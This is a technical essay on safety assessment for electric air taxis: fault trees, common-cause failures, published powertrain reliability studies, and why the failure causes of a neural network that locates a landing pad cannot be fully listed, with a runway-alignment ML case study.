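To see what to change, engineers list the minimal cut sets, which are combinations of basic events that together cause the top event, with every event in the combination needed. This tree has three: the camera alone, the computer alone, and the two batteries together. A set with one member is a single point of failure. If the top event were catastrophic, EASA's rules would forbid single points of failure, however improbable. Here the top event is hazardous, so the rules allow them, but these two fail too often. Adding a second camera and a second computer reduces the total probability of the top event to 6.5 × 10⁻¹² per flight, nearly all of it from the two batteries.

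### Hidden failures

The exposure time in the table is one flight, which assumes that everything worked at take-off. If a part is not used or checked on every flight, its exposure time runs from its last test.

Suppose the second battery is a standby that supplies no current until the first one fails, and mechanics test it every 100 flight hours. It could have failed at any time since the last test. The average probability that it has already failed is λT/2, or about 5 × 10⁻⁴, where *T* is the 100-hour test interval. The probability of losing both batteries is then 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, 200 times the figure in the table, even though the batteries are the same. An automatic test before each take-off would remove most of the increase. This is why fault trees often lead to maintenance requirements as well as design requirements.

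Protective devices are especially prone to hidden failures. The German design has a clutch that disconnects a malfunctioning motor from its rotor. The clutch doesn't have to open in normal flight, so if it seizes, the failure goes unnoticed until the clutch is needed.

### Where the basic events come from

A fault tree works down from an effect to its causes, while failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works up from the parts. For each part, engineers list the ways it can fail, the rate of each failure, and its effect on the system. This list supplies the tree's basic events and reveals failures that nobody thought of when drawing the tree.

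A part usually has several failure modes, which belong in different fault trees. Justin and colleagues sorted the faults of an electric drive by their effect at its output shaft. The drive produces no torque at a rate of 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which belongs in a tree for loss of lift. It produces too much torque at a rate of 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which belongs in a tree for a rotor that runs too fast.

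The failure rates are rough. Many of the rates in the NASA study come from a handbook that pools records from the early 1970s to 2014. Where the records contained no failures, the team assumed one failure in all the recorded hours. Jäger and colleagues had no separate data for a clutch that opens when it shouldn't and one that fails to open, so they gave both failures the same rate.

Even the constant failure rate is a simplification. New parts fail more often because of manufacturing defects, and old parts because of wear. Maintenance can also introduce faults. In *Assessment of Operational Reliability for eVTOL Vehicle Design*, Mali, Ahabchane and colleagues cite an analysis of 698 helicopter accidents in which about 21.5% happened within ten flight hours of maintenance or inspection. If accidents were spread evenly over the hundred hours after maintenance or inspection, 10% would happen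 in the first ten. Part of the excess may be because many helicopters go back for inspection before they reach a hundred hours, but the pattern is still a reason to doubt a constant rate.

### When another method fits better

A dependency diagram, also called a reliability block diagram, has the same logic as a fault tree but shows what has to work. Parts that are all needed appear in series, and parts that can replace each other appear in parallel. The diagram resembles the architecture more closely, so designers find it easier to check. Jäger and colleagues used such diagrams to find their minimal cut sets.

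Neither method deals well with the order of events. For example, if a camera fails before its monitor, the monitor raises an alarm and the aircraft diverts, but if the monitor fails first and nobody notices, a later camera failure goes undetected. An ordinary AND gate counts both orders as dangerous. A Markov model avoids this by listing the states that the system can be in, with a rate for each move from one state to another, including repairs. The model can become very large, because twenty parts that can each be working or failed have about a million possible combined states. Mali and colleagues prefer to model an air taxi and its inspections and repairs with Petri nets, a graphical method that allows conditions on each move.

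Model-based analysis, in which software finds the dangerous combinations of failures, is useful when the design keeps changing. Jäger and colleagues kept the architecture and the safety analysis in one modelling environment and repeated the analysis several times as they added parts.

Justin and colleagues also simulated how the aircraft would respond to faults during take-off, climb, cruise and descent. In one six-rotor design, a motor that delivered 85% of its torque overheated, while one that delivered only 10% did not. The researchers suspect that assumptions in their simulation caused this result. Even so, a fault tree with the single event "motor fails" cannot represent such a difference. They called the outcomes inconclusive for their six-rotor and eight-rotor designs controlled by rotor speed, because a better flight controller might have saved the aircraft.

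### Common causes

An AND gate multiplies the probability of the first failure by the probability of the second *given that the first has happened*. Engineers can use the ordinary rate for the second only if the failures are independent. If every cause were shared, losing both batteries would be as likely as losing one. Even if only 1% of battery failures have a cause that takes out both, such as a bad production batch, the probability of losing both rises from 6.4 × 10⁻¹² to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight. That is the whole allowance for losing the pad position, and adding a third battery from the same batch would not reduce it.

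So each AND gate in the tree is a claim that somebody has to check, using ARP4761's three common-cause analyses.

In a particular risk analysis, engineers take one outside threat at a time and trace what it could reach. For a broken propeller blade, they plot the fragments' paths through the airframe to see whether any crosses both parts of a redundant pair. The standard cautionary example is United Airlines flight 232 in July 1989, when a fan disc in the tail engine burst and the damage disabled all three hydraulic systems. The systems were separate in diagrams but ran close together in the tail.

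In zonal safety analysis, engineers go through the airframe by compartment rather than by threat, first on drawings and later on the real aircraft, and ask what each item could do to its neighbours. In an air taxi, they might find a coolant pipe above the connectors of two motor controllers, a hazard that a fault tree drawn from a wiring diagram would not reveal.

In a common mode analysis, engineers use a checklist to see whether supposedly independent parts share software, a supplier, a calibration tool or a mechanic. In May 1983, all three engines of Eastern Air Lines flight 855 lost oil because mechanics had fitted a part to each one without its oil seals. The crew restarted one engine and landed. Shared software is the usual concern in flight-control computers, and copies of a neural network raise the same problem.

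When engineers find a common cause, they either remove it or add it to the tree as a separate basic event above the AND gate it bypasses.

### What the powertrain studies found

Published fault trees for whole air taxis mostly cover the powertrain, whose parts resemble ones with a service record. Justin and colleagues calculated the rate of catastrophic power loss for six designs and compared event rates with EASA's target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

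| Design | Catastrophic power loss per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Four rotors, two turboshaft engines | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Four rotors, turbine generator and battery | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Four rotors, battery | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Six rotors, battery (two versions) | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Eight rotors, battery | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

None of the designs comes close to the target. In the all-electric designs, the main reason is that the rotors share parts. Each rotor has its own battery pack, but one cooling system serves all the packs, and one low-voltage battery powers all the motor controllers and the flight-control computer. By the study's component rates, a liquid cooling system fails at 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the low-voltage battery at 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Either rate alone is thousands of times the target.

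The team conclude that going from six rotors to eight makes the aircraft less reliable, because shared failures offset the benefit of the extra rotors. This is doubtful, because a shared failure can cancel that benefit but can't by itself make eight rotors worse than six. The team appear to have counted one cooling failure once for every group of rotors it would stop. The six-rotor aircraft crashes if it loses any two rotors, which gives 15 possible pairs. The eight-rotor aircraft crashes if it loses any three, which gives 56 possible groups. Multiplying the cooling failure rate by 15 and by 56 gives 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, almost exactly the published rates for losing too many rotors. The cooling failure is a single minimal cut set, so it should be counted once, which adds 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ to the rate for either design. With that correction, both designs still miss the target by a wide margin,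 but there is no longer a basis for ranking six rotors above eight.

For its second calculation, which is more useful for comparing designs, the team gave every rotor its own cooling and low-voltage supply and left out the rotor gearboxes. The eight-rotor aircraft and a six-rotor aircraft with two motors on each rotor both came out at 4.4 × 10⁻⁷. The ordinary six-rotor aircraft stayed at 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, because the team assumed that for a quarter of each flight it has too little spare power to survive the loss of one motor. Even the lower figure is over 400 times the target, and the parts that distribute electric power are the largest remaining contributor.

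Jäger and colleagues worked the other way, from the target to a design that would meet it. They started with a piloted, battery-powered aircraft with four rotors. With a single chain of computer, battery, controller and motor, each rotor would stop about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, and losing one rotor would be catastrophic. They judged that duplicating enough parts to meet the 10⁻⁹ target would make the aircraft too heavy and complicated.

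Instead they made losing a rotor less severe by adding two propellers at the rear. These counter the twisting force that appears when one rotor stops and the computer shuts down the opposite one. If the aircraft then stays controllable, as they assumed, losing a rotor is classified as only hazardous, with a target of 10⁻⁷, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for each rotor. Two motors per rotor, a choice of batteries for each controller and a standby channel in each controller brought the rate down to 1.06 × 10⁻⁸.

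A rotor that permanently operates incorrectly remained catastrophic, so each of the four rotors received a quarter of the target, 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. To meet it, the team added two ways of disconnecting each motor and three flight-control computers that vote. The total probability was 9.86 × 10⁻¹⁰, just under the target of 10⁻⁹. The design requires main-rotor motors with a combined power of at least 450 kW, twice the highest continuous power needed for flight.

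The figure for one rotor, 2.46 × 10⁻¹⁰, equals the square of the failure rate that the team assumed for one flight-control computer, so it seems to represent two particular computers failing together. Three computers form three pairs, which gives 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the same three computers serve all four rotors, that figure counts once for the whole aircraft, and the design still meets the target. If each rotor had its own three computers, the total would be about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the design would miss the target.

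The team also left cooling out of the assessment, although it dominated the electric designs in the NASA study. Both teams cite the same 2019 Boeing report for the electric motor, but the German team uses 9.24 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour and the NASA team uses 9.24 × 10⁻⁷. A margin of 1.4% means little when inputs differ by a factor of 100. The German study is better evidence about which changes help than about whether the finished design would pass.

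Boeing's own figures, summarised by Jäger and colleagues, show the same pattern. The figure for its four-rotor concept fell from 7.97 × 10⁻⁴ in 2019 to 1.78 × 10⁻⁹ in 2021, after engineers linked the rotors with shafts so that working motors could turn a failed motor's rotor. A version without the shafts reached 1.06 × 10⁻⁹ with many duplicated parts, but nobody had calculated the weight of those parts.

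### A fault tree with a pilot in it

*The Necessity of a Human Pilot in eVTOL* (2026), by staff of the Chinese air-taxi maker Aerofugia, combines fault trees with simulated drone encounters to argue for keeping a pilot on board. In the simulation, an air taxi descended along a fixed path while an uncontrolled drone crossed the area. The two came within ten metres of each other, which counted as a collision, in 18 of 10,000 runs.

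This 0.18% is a probability per encounter. To use it in a fault tree, engineers would also need the number of encounters per flight hour, which the simulation does not provide. With no avoiding action, a collision rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would allow one such encounter in about 1.8 million flight hours. That is a fair argument for equipment that detects and avoids drones. The simulation included no pilot, so it cannot show how a pilot would compare with an automatic system.

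The top event in the fault trees is the failure of one motor together with loss of the function that should handle it. For the aircraft without a pilot, the authors start from a target of 10⁻⁸ and divide it evenly among the main branches, so the tree necessarily meets the target. For the version with a pilot, they raise the probability of the same event to about 10⁻⁶ to allow for crowded city airspace, a figure they chose by judgement and did not derive from the simulation. The study therefore gives no usable estimate of how much safety a pilot adds.

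### The budget for one landing

For the example aircraft, the top event is a touchdown off the pad without warning, with a target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. With one landing per 15-minute flight, the target is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per landing. Shorter flights make the target per landing stricter. At the same hourly target, an airliner landing once after a five-hour flight would be allowed 5 × 10⁻⁹ per landing, twenty times as much.

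Three branches meet at an OR gate under the top event, so their budgets have to add up to the target:

| Branch | Budget per landing |
|---|---|
| Flight-control computers steer wrongly although the pad position is right | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Guidance receives a wrong pad position and nothing flags it | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Everything else, such as an error in the stored map of the pad | 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The split is a matter of judgement. The German team could divide the target by four because their rotors were identical, but these branches have little in common, and engineers would adjust the shares as they learned what each part could achieve. In the hazard assessment, an undetected wrong pad position had the whole target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Here it shares that target with other causes of the same accident, so its limit is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

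Conventional methods can deal with the first branch. Suppose three computers vote, each fails at the German team's rate of 1.57 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a test before each flight confirms that all three work. The probability that a given pair fails in 15 minutes is 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, and the three pairs together give 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹, less than half the budget. The common mode analysis is still demanding, because a shared cause behind one in 70,000 computer failures would use up the rest. This calculation covers only hardware. Developers don't assign a probability to mistakes in the computers' software, but address them by working to DAL A.

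The second branch ends in a diamond. Engineers can develop some of it, such as a knocked camera mount or a corrupted memory chip, using failure rates from handbooks and an FMEA. The remaining case is that the camera, computer and software all work as built, but the network still puts the pad in the wrong place.

None of the usual sources can supply a probability that the network mistakes a roof for a pad. Handbook failure rates come from counts of broken parts, and the network can make this mistake without any part breaking. Multiplying a rate by an exposure time doesn't work either, because a frozen network that places the pad correctly in one image will do so every time it receives that image. An FMEA starts from a list of parts and the ways each can fail, but the network's individual parameters have no failure modes that correspond to this mistake. Nor can engineers leave the probability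 blank and rely on a DAL, as they do for other software, because the fault tree's total would then omit the network's remaining wrong answers.

The aircraft needs an independent check anyway, and including it turns this branch into an AND gate, where the network must be wrong and the check must miss the error. The product of the two probabilities must be no more than 10⁻¹⁰, and the second must be the probability of a miss *when the network is wrong*. If low sun dazzles both the network's camera and the check's sensor, the check will miss errors far more often in those landings than it does on average. To estimate either probability, engineers have to know which conditions make the network wrong and how often the aircraft will meet them. They have to get this information elsewhere before they can combine it in a fault tree.

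## Why the faults of a learned component cannot be fully listed

The fault tree for the example aircraft ends in a diamond because nobody can say which conditions make the network locate the pad incorrectly. Engineers list the equivalent conditions for hardware, and for conventional software they have a method that makes such a list unnecessary. Neither approach works for a trained network, only partly because the list would be very long.

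### Parts, code and weights

A camera has a finite number of parts, and each can fail in a few ways that engineers know from physics and experience. A connector can come loose, short-circuit or corrode. If the camera had 200 parts with five failure modes each, its FMEA would have a thousand rows, which is tedious but feasible. When a part occasionally fails in a way nobody has recorded, engineers add a row, which also helps with later designs that use the part.

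Conventional software has no such list, because a program can contain any mistake a programmer can make. Developers instead trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Suppose the guidance software is required to reject any pad position more than 20 metres from the one on the map. A reviewer can find the lines that make the comparison, check them, and find the test that runs them. The reviewer can also trace code back to the requirements and spot any that serves none. Developers then measure structural coverage, the share of the program's statements and branches that the tests have run. Mistakes still get through, especially when the requirement itself is wrong, but reviewers can check each line against its stated purpose.

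Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why these checks fail for a network. A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, mean nothing to a human reader, so a reviewer can't connect any one of them to a requirement. Structural coverage doesn't help either, because every input exercises all the network's nodes to some degree, and a single test case can therefore produce 100% coverage.

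A learned component may not even have a precise requirement to trace. "Report the position of the landing pad" is clear, but nobody has written down what makes a patch of an image a pad. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) observe in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a study for NASA by Honeywell and SRI International, that developers typically have only a set of training examples instead of a conventional requirement.

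European guidance partly makes up for this by asking developers to document where the network came from. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers should be able to trace each version back to its raw data and training runs. Such a record helps investigators explain a mistake once they know about it, for example by showing that the training set contained no wet roofs. But it doesn't link a requirement to the weights that fulfil it, so it helps much less in finding the mistake beforehand.

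When a learned component gives a wrong output although nothing in it is broken, this is called a performance failure. Safety engineers normally use a model in which a fault (a cracked solder joint) causes an error (a wrong value inside the computer), which causes a failure (a wrong output). Performance failures fit this model poorly because it is hard to say what the fault is. When the network mistakes a roof for a landing pad, no single weight is wrong, and changing one to correct this answer would also change the answers to other images. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the fault–error–failure model needs rethinking for machine learning.

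### Classes of output and their causes

Engineers can still list the classes of output the component can produce. The table lists them for the landing network and gives one invented cause for each, none of which involves a broken part.

| Output | What guidance receives | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No pad position | Glare hides the markings |
| Wrong | A position too far from the true one | A painted roof resembles the pad |
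| Late | A position that was right a moment ago | A cluttered scene takes longer to process |
| Frozen | The same position, although the aircraft is moving | Fog makes successive images almost identical |
| Oscillating | A position that jumps back and forth | Two neighbouring pads match equally well |

The first three classes cover every way the output can be unacceptable at a given moment: missing, too inaccurate, or too late. Frozen and oscillating outputs are patterns over time, and they have their own rows because guidance responds to them differently. An oscillating position makes the aircraft swing from side to side, while a frozen one may look steady.

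The top-down hazard assessment still works for a learned component. Its list of failures is complete because it describes the component's output and does not depend on how the component works. For the landing network, the assessment lists loss of the pad position and an undetected wrong position. Both entries would be equally valid if a radio aid supplied the position.

Analysts can still overlook a class. Pai found such a gap in an earlier published assessment of the "No Entry" sign warning. That assessment listed a needless alert as a malfunction but equated a missing alert with loss of the alerting function. It left out the performance failure, in which all the equipment is working but the alert is missing because the network has failed to recognise the sign. Going through a fixed list of output classes for each function makes such omissions less likely.

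The last column of the table differs from the others because engineers have no way of knowing when it is complete. A fault scenario is a chain that leads from causes, including the surroundings, through the component's behaviour to a failure condition, so engineers would have to complete that column to list every fault scenario behind a wrong pad position. Analysts can finish an FMEA of the camera by working through its parts list, but the causes of performance failures lie partly in the city below the aircraft, which has no such list.

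Pai deals with this by making the learned component's insufficient performance a single basic event in his fault tree, without breaking it down into causes. He calls this a departure from conventional practice, which leaves software errors out. Engineers can give the event a probability budget without knowing its causes, but they can't calculate its probability by adding up the probabilities of those causes, as they could for a camera.

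### How long the list would be

Suppose engineers shrink each camera image to 128 grey values in a 16 by 8 grid, each with 256 possible levels. There are 256¹²⁸ possible images, or about 10³⁰⁸. A computer that had checked a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶. A real camera image has far more values, so even more images are possible.

This number alone does not show that the faults cannot be fully listed. Almost all of these images are visual noise that no camera will record, and conventional software also has enormous input spaces. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs. Because one written rule applies to every pair, developers don't test them all. They test some ordinary values and the boundaries where the rule changes.

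Listing the network's faults therefore depends on whether engineers can sort its inputs into groups within which it behaves the same way. They might describe each approach by ten conditions, such as the height of the sun, the cloud cover and the wear on the pad's paint, and divide each condition into five grades. This gives 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, groups. With enough computing power, they could simulate one approach from each group, which would be enough to find the faults if the network behaved the same way throughout every group.

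An image classifier that is right about one image may be wrong about a nearly identical one. Alves and colleagues describe classifiers that switched from "stop sign" to "birdcage" when a few pixels changed. They also cite an experiment by Su and colleagues in which changing a single pixel could make networks misclassify 73.8% of the attacked images. An algorithm picked those pixels to cause errors, and ARP4761 does not cover deliberate attacks. But Alves and colleagues also mention errors caused by resizing, cropping or a change of light, all of which happen in an ordinary descent. The landing pad grows larger in each successive image, and part of it may leave the frame. A correct answer on one image taken in low sun, with a wet roof and light haze, is therefore limited evidence about other images taken in the same conditions.

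The list of ten conditions may also omit one that nobody thought of, such as a rooftop tennis court with markings like the landing pad's. More computing power would let engineers simulate more combinations of the listed conditions, but none of those simulations would include the tennis court.

A learned controller has the same problem in another form. Imagine an aircraft with 12 rotors and a network that commands the motors directly. The engineers want to know whether it can cope with the failure of any one, two or three rotors:

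12 + 66 + 220 = 298 combinations

With six flight phases, ten wind classes and five visibility classes (relevant if the controller also uses camera images), there are 298 × 300 = 89,400 cases. At one minute per simulation, 300 computers would finish in about five hours, so this list is short enough to complete.

However, each of the 89,400 cases is a group of different conditions. A failed rotor might stop, stick at full power or drop to half power. Counting these three failure modes separately raises the number of rotor combinations to 6,570 and the number of cases to nearly two million. Even then, a single wind class contains steady winds and gusts from every direction. Grouping would work only if the controller responded the same way to every condition in a group, but it may handle a gust from the left well and one from the right badly.

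The cases also leave out the order and timing of events. The controller faces a different problem if a second rotor fails while the aircraft is still rolling from the first failure than if it fails when the aircraft is level, even though the same two rotors have failed. A slightly wrong command may do no harm by itself, but it can take the aircraft into a state that was rare in training, where the next command is worse. If three rotors can fail at any three different seconds of a 15-minute flight, there are about 1.6 × 10¹¹ possible sequences, before counting differences in the wind.

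Conventional controllers face the same sequences, but engineers can often use their equations to prove that the aircraft will recover from any state within certain limits. Such proofs are much harder for large networks. Guidance for learned controllers is also at an early stage. EASA only recently released for consultation a proposed issue of its AI concept paper that extends to reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error training method that developers often use for controllers.

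### A network whose wrong answers are all on a list

For some networks, engineers can find every wrong answer. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center did this for collision avoidance in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). ACAS X, the planned successor to the system that warns airline pilots of nearby traffic, takes its advice from a table computed in advance. Even a heavily reduced version of this table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while current avionics have a few hundred megabytes. The researchers trained networks to reproduce the tables of two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, one for turns and one for climbs and descents.

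The version for turns uses 40 small networks, each with three inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and its relative heading. The table has 32 values for distance and 41 for each angle, which makes 53,792 combinations per network. The version for climbs and descents uses nine networks with 4,053,465 combinations each. The team ran every network on every combination and compared the answers with the table. Wherever a network was wrong, they stored the correct answer separately. In flight, the software would check for a stored answer first and use the network only if there was none.

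On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.65% of the combinations for turns and 97.77% of those for climbs and descents. That leaves roughly 7,500 exceptions in the system for turns and 810,000 in the system for climbs and descents. With the exceptions included, the systems take up 4.76 MiB and 223 MiB, respectively. The engineers did not need to find out why the networks were wrong, because they had a complete list of the inputs that produced wrong answers.

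This works because there are few enough inputs to try them all and the table gives the right answer for each. The landing network meets neither condition. Engineers can't collect or simulate every possible image, and they know the true pad position only for the images they have.

The guarantee is also limited to the combinations in the table, and the software rounds each real encounter to the nearest one. With 41 values for a full circle, neighbouring bearings are about 9° apart. If the table's advice is bad for an encounter, the combined system gives the same bad advice. Christensen and colleagues say that their systems cover only part of the range required in service. They estimate that the full range would produce about 1.2 billion states for each part of the system for turns.

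### Objections to the argument

McDermid and colleagues at the University of York argue that autonomy calls for additions to the established safety process, not a replacement. Single points of failure still matter, for instance, and conventional parts still need an FMEA. The York framework adds a search for hazards scenario by scenario, because the surroundings are too complex for a single general list. It also distinguishes errors in the system's picture of the world from decisions that would be bad even with a perfect picture. If the system misplaces the landing pad, the error is in the picture, so engineers know to look for its causes in the camera and the network, not in the guidance software.

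This seems to describe the work correctly, and it is consistent with keeping the top-down hazard assessment, but it doesn't complete the list of causes. McDermid and colleagues raise the concern that the scenarios may not be sufficient, and they admit that their approach doesn't specify precisely how much evidence a safety case needs. For example, a manufacturer that has examined 10,000 scenarios can't tell from the framework whether it should examine another 10,000.

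Another objection is that performance failures need no special category. If engineers describe the ODD fully and require a correct output throughout it, every wrong output has a familiar explanation. Either the network failed to meet its requirement inside the ODD, or the conditions were outside the ODD because somebody wrote it wrongly or allowed the aircraft to leave it. Aviation already has procedures for such mistakes.

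Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that an ODD is always an approximation. The range of a single parameter may be obvious, but the links between parameters can be almost impossible to define in advance, especially when they depend on the weather. An ODD for the example aircraft might permit low sun and wet roofs without anyone having considered the glare they produce together.

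Their answer is to derive the ODD from recorded data. Each recorded set of conditions receives a function αᵢ(*x*) that is 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance from it. The method combines these as

α(*x*) = 1 − ∏ (1 − αᵢ(*x*))

and counts the conditions *x* as part of the ODD if α(*x*) reaches a threshold. If the records contain low sun and wet roofs separately but never together, the method can recognise the combination as unfamiliar. It can do so only for parameters that somebody chose to record, though, so a rooftop tennis court would go unnoticed unless the data described the neighbouring roofs. Nor does familiarity with the conditions guarantee a correct answer from the network.

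Classifying a wrong output as a requirements error is still useful because it makes someone responsible for correcting the requirement, but it doesn't help anyone find the error before the flight.

A sceptic could reply that assessments of conventional aircraft are incomplete too. Alves and colleagues cite Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft. They argue that hazard and safety assessments mostly assume, without examination, that handing control back to the pilots is safe. If regulators accept gaps like this in conventional aircraft, it seems unfair to demand a complete list of faults for a network.

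Requiring a complete list of faults would be unfair, but gaps in the list are harder to close for a learned component than for a conventional one. When investigators discover a new failure mode in a pump, the finding applies to similar pumps, and fixing it usually leaves the pump's other failure modes much as they were. Retraining a network to handle wet roofs changes weights throughout the network, so the new version may get images wrong that the old one got right. Alves and colleagues also note that traditional assurance draws on decades of service experience, which learned components do not yet have. It is reasonable to accept some unknown failures in a network, but engineers would still not know how many remain or how often they will occur.

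Advocates of control-based hazard analysis object more fundamentally that listing component failures was already the wrong way to understand accidents, because accidents also happen when every part works as intended. Their best-known method is Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts look for commands that would be unsafe in a given situation, whether or not anything has broken. Alves and colleagues favour STPA, with suitable extensions, partly because traditional methods focus on component failures and deal poorly with complicated exchanges of control between people and automation.

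Performance failures fit into such an analysis more easily than into an FMEA, because the analysts do not assume that something must break. For the example aircraft, they would identify "continue the descent" as an unsafe command when the aircraft is not above the pad, and a wrong pad position as one reason guidance might issue it. To go further, they would have to list the causes of a wrong position from the network, and nobody can complete that list. The analysis also produces no probability to compare with the budget of 10⁻¹⁰ per landing.

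## Finding and writing down the failure conditions of a learned component

Engineers can list all the unacceptable outputs of a learned component, but not all their causes. A practical search therefore starts with the outputs, works up to their effects on the aircraft, and looks for causes last. The resulting table has a complete list of outputs but an incomplete list of causes.

Engineers use the term "failure condition" both for states of the aircraft and for what a subsystem or a network does wrong. If the table includes these lower-level conditions, it has to show which aircraft-level condition each can lead to.

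### A procedure for an unfinished list

For the example air taxi's pad detector, the work could go like this:

1. Fix the boundary of the component. Here it runs from the raw camera image to the position that guidance receives, so cropping and resizing are inside it.
2. Go through the output classes (absent, wrong, late, frozen, oscillating) and ask of each whether guidance would notice.
3. Trace each answer up to an effect on the aircraft and class it by severity.
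4. Look for causes under five headings: ODD parameters, gaps in the training data, changes to the sensor, image corruption, and other failures on the aircraft.
5. Decide what to do about each cause, such as restricting the ODD, collecting images, adding a test or changing the design.
6. Keep a row for causes that nobody has found, so that the probability budget covers them too.

If the aircraft is drifting sideways at two metres per second, a position that is half a second old is wrong by a metre. Guidance that checks the time stamp can discard the late position, which leaves it with no position, while guidance without that check uses the wrong position as if it were valid. A frozen output has the same effects, so late and frozen outputs each lead to one of the two failure conditions already in the hazard assessment.

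If the position output oscillates, it may be right on average, and the aircraft may come down in the middle of the pad but swinging from side to side. It could then tip over on touchdown. The hazard assessment has no row for this, so the engineers have to add one.

Step 4 takes most of the time. Ten ODD parameters with five grades each have millions of combinations but only 1,125 pairs of grades, such as low sun with a wet roof, and a few experts could read through those pairs in some days. Engineers can also use the list to find gaps in the data by counting the training images for each pair and looking for zeros. They would list a replacement lens, a recalibration or a camera software update under sensor changes, and raindrops, blur from vibration and dead pixels under image corruption.

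Failures in other components can change the camera's view. If a motor stops and the aircraft descends at a tilt, the pad appears at an angle that may be missing from the training images. Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, conclude that FHA and FMEA are both poor at finding such interactions. They see more promise in functional failure identification and propagation (FFIP), in which engineers give every function a set of states, such as healthy, degraded and lost, and simulate how a fault spreads, even between parts with no direct connection. Unlike FHA and FMEA, FFIP doesn't rank the risks. It also can't predict how much a tilt degrades a network's output, so engineers would have to measure that first.

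Nobody can say when step 4 is complete, but two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many causes they have missed, using the method ecologists use for animal populations. Suppose one team finds 30 causes and the other finds 25, with 15 in common. The second team found half of the first team's causes. If it also found half of all the causes, there are 50 in total. The teams found 40 between them, so about ten are missing. This estimate will usually be too low, because both teams tend to find the obvious causes and miss the same unusual ones.

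### A runway-alignment system assessed under ARP4761

The fullest public example of such an assessment is *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026), which the FAA funded and published. It assesses a system that steers an aircraft towards the runway's centreline after touchdown. The team, from GE companies, invented the system for the study and, to make the exercise demanding, assumed that it needed DAL A.

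The aircraft has three cameras, on the nose, the left wing and the right wing. Each camera feeds its own perception subsystem, which consists of an input filter and a trained network. The filter is meant to block images that differ too much from the training data. The network computes the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the centreline. A flight management system uses the outputs of all three subsystems to calculate a correction, and the autopilot carries it out.

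For the network, the team used public data and models from other researchers, who had recorded images in a flight simulator while a Cessna 208B moved along one runway at Grant County International Airport. The 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images were divided almost equally between morning, afternoon, overcast and night. All came from a camera on the right wing, so the results provide no direct evidence about the nose or left-wing cameras. Before training, the researchers cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose and reduced each image to 128 grey values, each the average of the brightest pixels in one small square.

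They trained one network on each of the four kinds of lighting and a fifth on all of them. The table gives the loss on the test images. The loss is the sum of the average squared errors of the two outputs, so lower is better.

| Trained on | Tested on morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
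| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The team assessed the network trained on all four conditions. Its loss at night is 15.7, four to six times its loss in the other conditions. The training set has slightly more night images than images of any other kind, so a shortage of them can't be the reason. The networks trained on one kind of daylight also do fairly well on the other kinds, so for these networks the important boundary is between day and night. Engineers could not have known this from the ODD alone. They had to test each condition separately, because an average over all the test images would have hidden the problem.

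The loss is still a poor guide to safety. If it is in square metres and comes entirely from the distance, a value of 15.7 could mean errors of about 4 metres in every image, or errors of 40 metres in one image in a hundred and almost none in the rest. An aircraft might tolerate the 4-metre errors but not the 40-metre ones.

The team's FHA followed ARP4761. For each function they considered loss and malfunction, in eight flight phases from standing at the gate to landing. They recorded six failure conditions at three levels:

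| Level | Failure condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of lateral steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
| Whole system | Incorrect lateral steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
| Perception subsystems | Loss of lateral correction data | All three subsystems stop giving answers |
| Perception subsystems | Hazardously misleading lateral correction | The three answers together lead to a wrong path |
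| Network | Robustness failure | Noise, tilt or stretching that was missing from the training data causes a wrong answer |
| Network | Out-of-distribution input | A sensor update, recalibration or new processor changes the images, and the filter rejects them |

The team classified all six failure conditions as catastrophic, and all six apply to the landing phase. The team did not count on a human to override the autopilot, which is the cautious choice after the 737 MAX accidents.

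In the last row, the filter causes a loss of output where the output might otherwise have been wrong. This doesn't lower the severity on this aircraft, because lost and wrong outputs are both catastrophic. The filter helps only if another camera's subsystem still works, but a software update to all three cameras could make all three filters reject their images at once.

Trading undetected wrong positions for lost ones helps more on the example air taxi, because an undetected wrong position is catastrophic while a lost one is hazardous. But the target for a lost position is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, or one landing in 40 million. A filter that rejected every image on one approach in a thousand would exceed that by a factor of 40,000. The manufacturer would need a filter that almost never rejects a whole approach, or diversions routine enough that a lost position could be classified as less severe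 than hazardous.

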